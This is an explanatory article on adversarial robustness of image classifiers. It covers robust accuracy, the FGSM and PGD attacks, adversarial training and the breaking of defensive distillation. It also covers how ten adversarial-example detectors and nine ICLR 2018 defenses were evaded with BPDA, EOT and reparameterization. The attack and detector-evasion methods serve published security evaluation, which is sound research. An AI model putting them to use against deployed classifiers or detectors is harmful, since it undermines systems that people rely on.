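# Adversarial robustness leaderboards: a decade of optimizing one safety metric

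## What a robust-accuracy score measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". These programs do very well on ordinary pictures. Yet almost any picture that a standard network labels correctly can be altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network labels it wrongly. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a model misclassifies it.

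Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly after a given attack has altered each image within a stated limit. In April 2026, the leading model for small color photographs on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

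### Small changes that flip a label

The problem first came up in security software. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attack on programs that detect malware in PDF files. Such a detector computes a continuous score for each file and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. The attack starts from a malicious file and changes it step by step in whatever direction lowers the score fastest. If a step takes the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The paper already warned that the descent can stop in a flat region while the score is still above zero, so that the attack fails for reasons that have little to do with how secure the detector is.

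Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and brought the problem to image recognition. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a well-known image network classified a whole row of altered photographs as ostriches.

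Random noise lowers accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each has 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker may move each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. He lowers every number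 that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, so that all 3,072 small effects push the total the same way:

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored +0.9 as a dog now scores below zero. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, the effects would mostly have cancelled and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02, which is why noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size. The shift caused by the attack also grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays the same. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, because their designers favor near-linear components that are easy to train.

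### Stating what the attacker may do

A robust-accuracy score means little without a list of what the attack was allowed to do, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck. Security researchers call this list a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

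The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a distance limit. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change at once, each by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions. The two limits permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by half its range stays within that ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

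A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. Substitutes can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. When Szegedy and his co-authors tested examples made for one digit classifier on a different one, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

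Most of the test images come from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs and, in its standard version, a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the ranking, set the limits at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for both CIFAR collections and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. These values came from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same for any change within the limit.

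Real attackers need not keep their changes to each pixel within a fixed limit. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues defend testing within these narrow limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, and because the limits are precise enough for a claim to be shown false. They also give a reason to test the worst case even when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversarial search may find it directly.

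### Attacking a network, and training against the attack

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse on image x with correct label y. A white-box attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to increase the loss. The attack uses gradients, as training does. The gradient of the loss with respect to x gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss.

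Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), where ε is the limit on each pixel value:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a linear two-class model, this is the attack in the worked example above, and no allowed attack does better. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step may fail. FGSM still made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

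Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the allowed bound. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the projection clips each pixel's change to the limit. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and each step moves it by 2. After four upward steps it is at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the bound, and an attacker can rerun it from other points.

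The obvious defense is to train on attacked images, known as adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that the field still uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images and labels. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging allowed change δ for each image, and the outer part finds the weights that keep the average damage lowest. In practice, the training program attacks every batch of images with PGD and updates the weights on the attacked versions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

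If the inner maximum were exact, a loss close to zero would guarantee that no allowed attack works. PGD only approximates it, and a poor approximation can make a network look robust when it isn't. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM images and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

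### Why the score is an upper bound

Ideally, a robust-accuracy score would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly at every point inside the bound. Checking every point is infeasible because, with a limit of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 combinations for one image. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

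Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images on which it finds no misclassified point inside the bound. If the attack does find one, that proves the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have stepped too coarsely, stopped too early or started in a bad direction. The count includes all the truly robust images plus an unknown number on which the attack was not good enough, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Removing the images that a better attack breaks can only lower the model's recorded score or leave it unchanged.

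Mądry and colleagues tested one network with several attacks, keeping its weights and the 8/255 bound the same. The differences in its robust accuracy show how much the score depends on the attack.

| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| FGSM (white-box) | 56.1% |
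| PGD, 7 steps (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps (white-box) | 45.8% |

This network looks ten points more robust under FGSM than under the 20-step attack. Later attacks lowered its accuracy only slightly, but the choice of attack can matter much more for other defenses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested an ImageNet defense that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Its accuracy was 75% under an evaluation like its designers' own and 0% under a stronger attack.

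When an attack misses adversarial examples, the robust-accuracy score is too high, and adding test images does not correct this error. Clean accuracy estimated from a random sample of test images may be a little high or a little low, but a larger sample narrows the error. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat the reported robust-accuracy figure as a proxy for the true risk. They call the gap between the two "obscurity", meaning how much of the model's weakness the attack failed to find. A model can score high because it has few adversarial examples or because the attack has trouble finding them, for instance when the model's gradients are useless as a guide (obfuscated gradients).

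*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a defense has to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Anyone proposing a defense should therefore try an adaptive attack, which is designed against that defense with full knowledge of how it works. Even then, the evidence is only as good as the effort put into the attack. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the claim is that no attack succeeds, and they point out that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone ran them.

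Certified robustness is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within the allowed limit can alter the label. No future attack can reduce this share, but the guarantee covers only the images checked, and it tends to be weak unless the designers built or trained the network with the proof in mind. Croce and colleagues left certified figures out of their ranking because they often fall far below the true value, while attack-based figures are typically much closer to it.

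### Climbing the score

Hill-climbing on a metric means making many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Most machine learning works this way. Carlini's slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* reduce the routine to a few lines of code that train a model, measure its accuracy on the test images, announce a new state of the art if the accuracy exceeds 96%, and otherwise keep tuning. The robustness version replaces the test images with the output of an attack run on those images and the model.

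A change to a model can raise its robust-accuracy score by removing adversarial examples or by making the attack worse at finding them. Selecting for higher scores keeps both kinds of change, even if no one intends it. A researcher who tries fifty variants and publishes the one with the best score may well have picked the one that most hinders the attack.

The best credible score on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 bound has risen from 44% to about 74%. Did robustness also improve, and if so, did it improve only against the changes that the bound allows?

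## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, broken in 2016 and 2017

Before the field had a standard test, researchers chose which attacks to test their own defenses against. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used defensive distillation to reduce their attack's success rate on a digit classifier from about 95% to less than 0.5%. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified the same attack and succeeded 96.4% of the time.

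### Training at a high temperature

A classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Its last layer, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it divides all the logits by a larger number, which makes the probabilities more even.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for security:

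1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the labels, at the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

They expected the probabilities to keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising T makes the output probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. The temperature returns to 1 after training, but they thought the lower sensitivity would remain in the weights and said this needed further analysis.

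They tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had designed earlier. It uses gradients to rank pixels by how much each would push the image toward a chosen wrong class, sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value and repeats. It stops if it has not succeeded after changing 112 values, about 14% of a digit image. They ran it 900 times on each network, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for 100 images. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points.

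In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM, in which distillation cut the attack's success rate on digits from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The original distillation paper had acknowledged that other attacks might still work. It had also argued that distillation would not start an "arms race", because the known attacks were already close to optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could adapt them.

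### Why the attacks stalled

The argument about sensitivity holds for fixed logits, but training changes them. Suppose an ordinary network with three classes gives a picture the logits 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits of 500, 200 and 100 to produce the same probabilities, because the softmax divides them by 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large and the softmax no longer divides them by 100.

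An attacker who will accept any wrong answer usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that logit's class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (dog, cat, truck) | 5, 2, 1 | 500, 200, 100 |
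| Probability of "cat" | 0.047 | about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Gradient for the "dog" logit | −0.064 | about −5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Gradient for the "cat" logit | 0.047 | about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

The 32-bit numbers these programs use cannot represent anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the distilled network's gradients to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the image.

A distilled network still has adversarial examples. If one network's logits are exactly a hundred times another's on every picture, the two networks always give the same label and so have the same adversarial examples. The logits of real distilled networks are not exact multiples of those of ordinary networks, but Carlini and Wagner found that they were larger by about the expected amount. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary digit network and 482 for one distilled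 at a temperature of 100.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the tiny gradients themselves. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother and therefore harder to attack. The tiny gradients were an early case of what researchers later called obfuscated gradients.

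### Moving the loss to the logits

Carlini and his doctoral adviser, David Wagner, first repaired JSMA, mainly by dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax, which brought the gradients back to a normal size. On a distilled network, the repaired attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of digit images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the higher success rate does not show that distillation makes a network weaker.

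In August 2016 they published a stronger and more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and Z(x′) are the logits. The function f measures how far the logit for t is below the highest of the others, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. The number κ, normally 0, sets how far the logit for t should exceed the others. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the program finds it by binary search.

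In the example above, an attacker who wants "cat" faces a gap of 3 on the ordinary network and 300 on the distilled one. On both networks, the gradient of f is +1 for the "dog" logit and −1 for the "cat" logit. It doesn't shrink when the logits grow, because the attack never uses the softmax.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, did worst. The adversarial examples from the best and worst versions differed in quality by a factor of three.

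Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images, on both ordinary and distilled networks. They counted any adversarial example as a success, however large the change, so the size of the change is a better measure of how much protection distillation added. The averages below are for attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Average change needed | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
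|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On digits, the attack changed 19 pixels, far fewer than the 112 at which JSMA stopped. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit of distillation marginal, which fits the digits better than CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by roughly 80%. Even so, the largest change on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, within the 8/255 (about 0.031) that later became the usual limit.

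They also checked the effect of temperature. In the original tests on digits, JSMA's success rate had fallen from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24.67% at 5 and 0.45% at 100. With the new attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average distance to an adversarial example, so raising it had made JSMA fail more often without making the network harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They set κ high to make adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with great confidence, then tested them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, all of them worked. For transfer between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for nearly all of them to work.

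FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after an attacker divided the logits by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

By May 2017, the defense's designers agreed that it "can now be evaded". In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) attributed this partly to gradient masking, meaning that distillation had destroyed the gradients that the attacks relied on instead of reducing the model's errors. They proposed a version that kept the temperature at 1 and added an "outlier" class for inputs about which the first network was unsure. To check for masking, this time they also tested it with adversarial examples made on other networks. They tried it only on digits, called the evaluation preliminary and reported that one of their three attacks could still succeed within a narrow range of settings.

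A conference rejected Carlini's paper, with reviewers finding "no real insights" in it, but it became one of the most cited in computer security. Carlini (2022) criticizes parts of it himself in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*. He is happiest with its central message, that researchers should test defenses with attacks built on gradient descent. Many attacks at the time relied on clever rules for picking pixels, which he argues are very hard to adapt to a defended model. But he thinks his attack was too complicated. It ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent inside a 20-step search for c, and had several other refinements that each improved it by about 5%. PGD does without most of this and works well enough, so he considers it the better attack. He also regrets not naming his attack, missing earlier work and not making clear that real attackers may make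 large changes to an input.

### Ten detectors

Classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved so difficult that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. Some used another neural network as the detector. Others relied on statistical differences between natural and altered images, or on whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

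Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The second has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The third knows the detection method but has to attack a copy trained on other data and rely on the attack transferring.

To attack a classifier and its detector together, they usually combined the two into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags the image. They then ran their 2016 attack on the combined function, targeting one of the ordinary wrong classes. An image that the function assigns to this class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

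| Method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Detects 98.5% on digits | 100% success on digits, with a 10% larger change |
| Separate network that reads the image | Detects 98% on digits | 100% success on digits, with a change about 10% larger |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evades it with a 34% larger change |
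| Statistics of the image's principal components | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on digits |
| Classifier that sees only the main principal components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage detects 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | No need for a special attack |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails on digits and CIFAR-10 | No need for a special attack |
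| Density of features in the last hidden layer | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on digits with an 86% larger change |
| Disagreement when random units are switched off (dropout) | Detects 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with a change 80% larger on digits and five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Stops 80% of weak adversarial examples | Evades it with no larger change |

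None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew about it. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The attacker with a copy also did well. Against the extra-class detector, 98% of the examples made on the copy fooled the original. That was the same share as without the defense, and the changes had to be only 4% larger.

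The principal-component detector relied on a real but misleading statistical difference. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Altered digits differed from natural ones in the last few components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the digit images, where natural pixels are almost always exactly zero and an attack not designed to evade the detector leaves small nonzero values. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

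The dropout detector was the hardest to break. It runs the classifier 30 times with different units switched off at random and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, and the detector seemed far stronger than it was because it still caught 60% of the images. The softmax was again the cause, because the detector measured variation in the output probabilities, which left the attack without a usable gradient. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomized network and used the logits of each to look for one change that fooled them all. This worked 98% of the time. They still called the detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", although the altered CIFAR-10 images looked the same as the originals to a person.

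### A test that the defender chose

At this stage, designers scored their own defense by how often a fixed attack of their choosing failed against it, and the attack was often weak. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, had not meant FGSM to find the best adversarial examples. Inflating the logits raised this score by 95 percentage points.

A stronger attack could evade a detector more often even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. The detector network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of images altered with FGSM or JSMA. Against the 2016 attack it caught 81%, and it also raised a false alarm on 28% of natural images. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every image would catch every attack.

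Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use the strongest known attacks, show that an adaptive attack also fails, report false alarms, and test on more than images of digits. Most of the papers they examined had done none of this. They also asked researchers to publish their code. They could not get code for seven of the ten methods, even after writing to the authors, and had to rebuild those defenses before attacking them.

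## Nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018

By 2018, designers of new defenses usually tested them with iterative attacks such as PGD, and some of the defenses seemed to withstand these attacks. That year the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses. In February, before the conference, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published the first version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which they attacked most of these defenses.

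Athalye and his co-authors left out papers that offered a mathematical proof of robustness or claimed it only against black-box attackers. The final version of their paper covers the remaining nine, which all claimed white-box robustness. These defenses used different datasets and distance limits, so they attacked each one under the threat model its designers had stated. For most of the CIFAR-10 defenses, this was an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, they counted an attack as successful only if it produced a randomly chosen wrong class, because confusing similar classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman, may not be a meaningful error.

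Evaluation took up about half of most of the defense papers, according to the slides for the talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A white-box attack computes its gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the classifier to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives of all the steps. One bad derivative can spoil the whole product, and Athalye and his co-authors describe three ways this happens.

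Shattered gradients occur when a step in the defense has no derivative, or when the computed gradient is wrong, for instance because of numerical errors. One example is thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues that compares each pixel value with a series of thresholds and replaces the value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The designers, who included Goodfellow, wanted to break up the near-linear behavior that he had earlier blamed for adversarial examples.

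Stochastic gradients occur when the defense changes the network or its input at random on every run. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed such a defense, SAP, in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. In each layer, SAP keeps a random selection of neurons, favoring those with larger outputs. It scales up the outputs of the neurons it keeps and sets the rest to zero. An attacker who computes the gradient for one selection learns how to fool that version of the network, but the next run uses a different selection.

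Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the chain of steps is very long. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, has such a chain. Before classifying an image, it uses a generative model that estimates how probable images are to rebuild the input as a nearby, more probable image. Song and colleagues dismissed a white-box attack on the whole system because of the vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

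### BPDA: a substitute on the backward pass

Many defenses have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image x and f is an ordinary classifier. If g has no useful derivative, the attacker can keep it on the forward pass and replace it with something smoother on the backward pass. Athalye and his co-authors call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Because g should leave a natural image nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

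∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the image with g, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to change the original one.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A toy classifier takes two pixels, A and B, and its score is the rounded B minus the rounded A, minus 90. It answers "dog" if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel's value by up to 8, in steps of 2.

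| | A | B | A rounded | B rounded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 101 | 203 | 96 | 208 | 22 |
| After one BPDA step | 103 | 201 | 96 | 208 | 22 |
| After two BPDA steps | 105 | 199 | 112 | 192 | −10 |

Ordinary PGD moves neither pixel in this image. Raising A from 101 to 102 makes no difference after rounding, so its derivative is zero, and so is B's. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass, which gives a derivative of −1 for A and +1 for B, so the attacker raises A and lowers B. The first step does not change the score, but the second takes both pixels past a rounding boundary and the label flips. The rounding even helps the attacker here, because it turns a change of 4 into a change of 16.

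The attacker has to keep the real g on the forward pass to compute the gradient at the image the classifier receives. When Athalye and his co-authors used the substitute on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The identity function cannot replace thermometer encoding because the encoding turns one number into ten. The attack uses a substitute that turns 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The six nonzero entries are in the same positions as the 1s in the real code, but they rise and fall with the pixel's value.

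Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack for encoded images. A network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, but BPDA reduced that to 1% at about half the usual limit and to 0% at the full limit. The group also combined the encoding with adversarial training on images from its own attack, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and his co-authors measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and his co-authors explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and had not adapted to a stronger one.

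A gradient can also count as shattered if it exists but points the wrong way. Ma and colleagues studied detecting adversarial examples from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbors, measured in the network's inner layers. They tried to evade their own detector by adding these distances to the attack's loss, but never succeeded. Athalye and his co-authors found that the gradient was misleading because it was computed as if the image would keep the same neighbors while the attack changed it. They ignored the detector instead of repairing the gradient, and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. With changes to the image limited to about half the usual size, this attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the altered images as natural.

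### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Against a randomized defense, the attacker can aim for a change that works on average over the random choices. This technique, which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017, is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a random transformation t to the image, the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients:

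∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves the image along their mean.

A defense by Xie and colleagues enlarges a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random size of at most 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each picture. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of versions, and the classifier still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They considered an attack on many more versions "computationally impossible".

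An attacker using EOT can sample from the 12,528 versions instead of going through them all. Drawing new ones at every step keeps the attack from overfitting to a few. Athalye and his co-authors counted the attack as successful on a picture only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs, and it still succeeded on every picture. They also argue that a model isn't more robust just because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

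For SAP, they averaged ten gradients at each step and reported 9% accuracy at about half the usual limit and 0% at the full limit. Dhillon and colleagues had already averaged gradients over random draws, but nearly all their tests used the one-step FGSM.

Breaking some defenses required both techniques. Guo and colleagues had tested five ways of transforming an ImageNet picture before classification, and the best kept more than 60% accuracy. Athalye and his co-authors used EOT against random cropping, and BPDA against JPEG compression and against reducing the number of color levels. The other two transformations were random and had no usable derivative. One dropped pixels and filled them in, and the other, called quilting, replaced small patches with patches from clean pictures. Combining EOT with BPDA defeated both, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest of the five.

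### Reparameterization: searching where the gradients work

The third technique is for defenses that repair an image through a long optimization loop, g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, computing gradients through f(h(z)) instead of through the loop.

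Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, relies on a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify an image, the defense searches for the z whose picture is closest to it and labels that picture instead. The attack therefore looks for an adversarial example among the generator's own pictures by minimizing

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original digit x, and the second is small when the classifier gets the picture wrong. This search found an adversarial example every time. The average change was about 1.46 times as large as for an undefended network.

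Reparameterization found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures. These would fool a Defense-GAN that always picked the closest picture, but they did not fool the real one. Its search is only approximate, so it changes even an image that the generator could have produced exactly, and this change is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and his co-authors then attacked the real system with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.

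### How many fell

In the table, the limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.031 unless stated otherwise.

| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50%, or 80% with adversarial training | 0%, or 30% with adversarial training |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
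| Nearest-neighbor detector (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | No success for the designers' own attack | 5% |
| SAP (CIFAR-10) | Stochastic | Better than an undefended network, mostly under FGSM | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (digits) | Vanishing or exploding | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
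| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (CIFAR-10, limit 0.015) | None | 16% | Not reduced |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. "Completely" is a slight overstatement, since PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy under attack and thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30%. Later summaries give different totals, partly because the paper changed. The first version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covered eight defenses, leaving out cascade adversarial training, and said that all seven with obfuscated gradients had been circumvented. Carlini later simplified the result on a slide to seven "broken" and two "correct" defenses.

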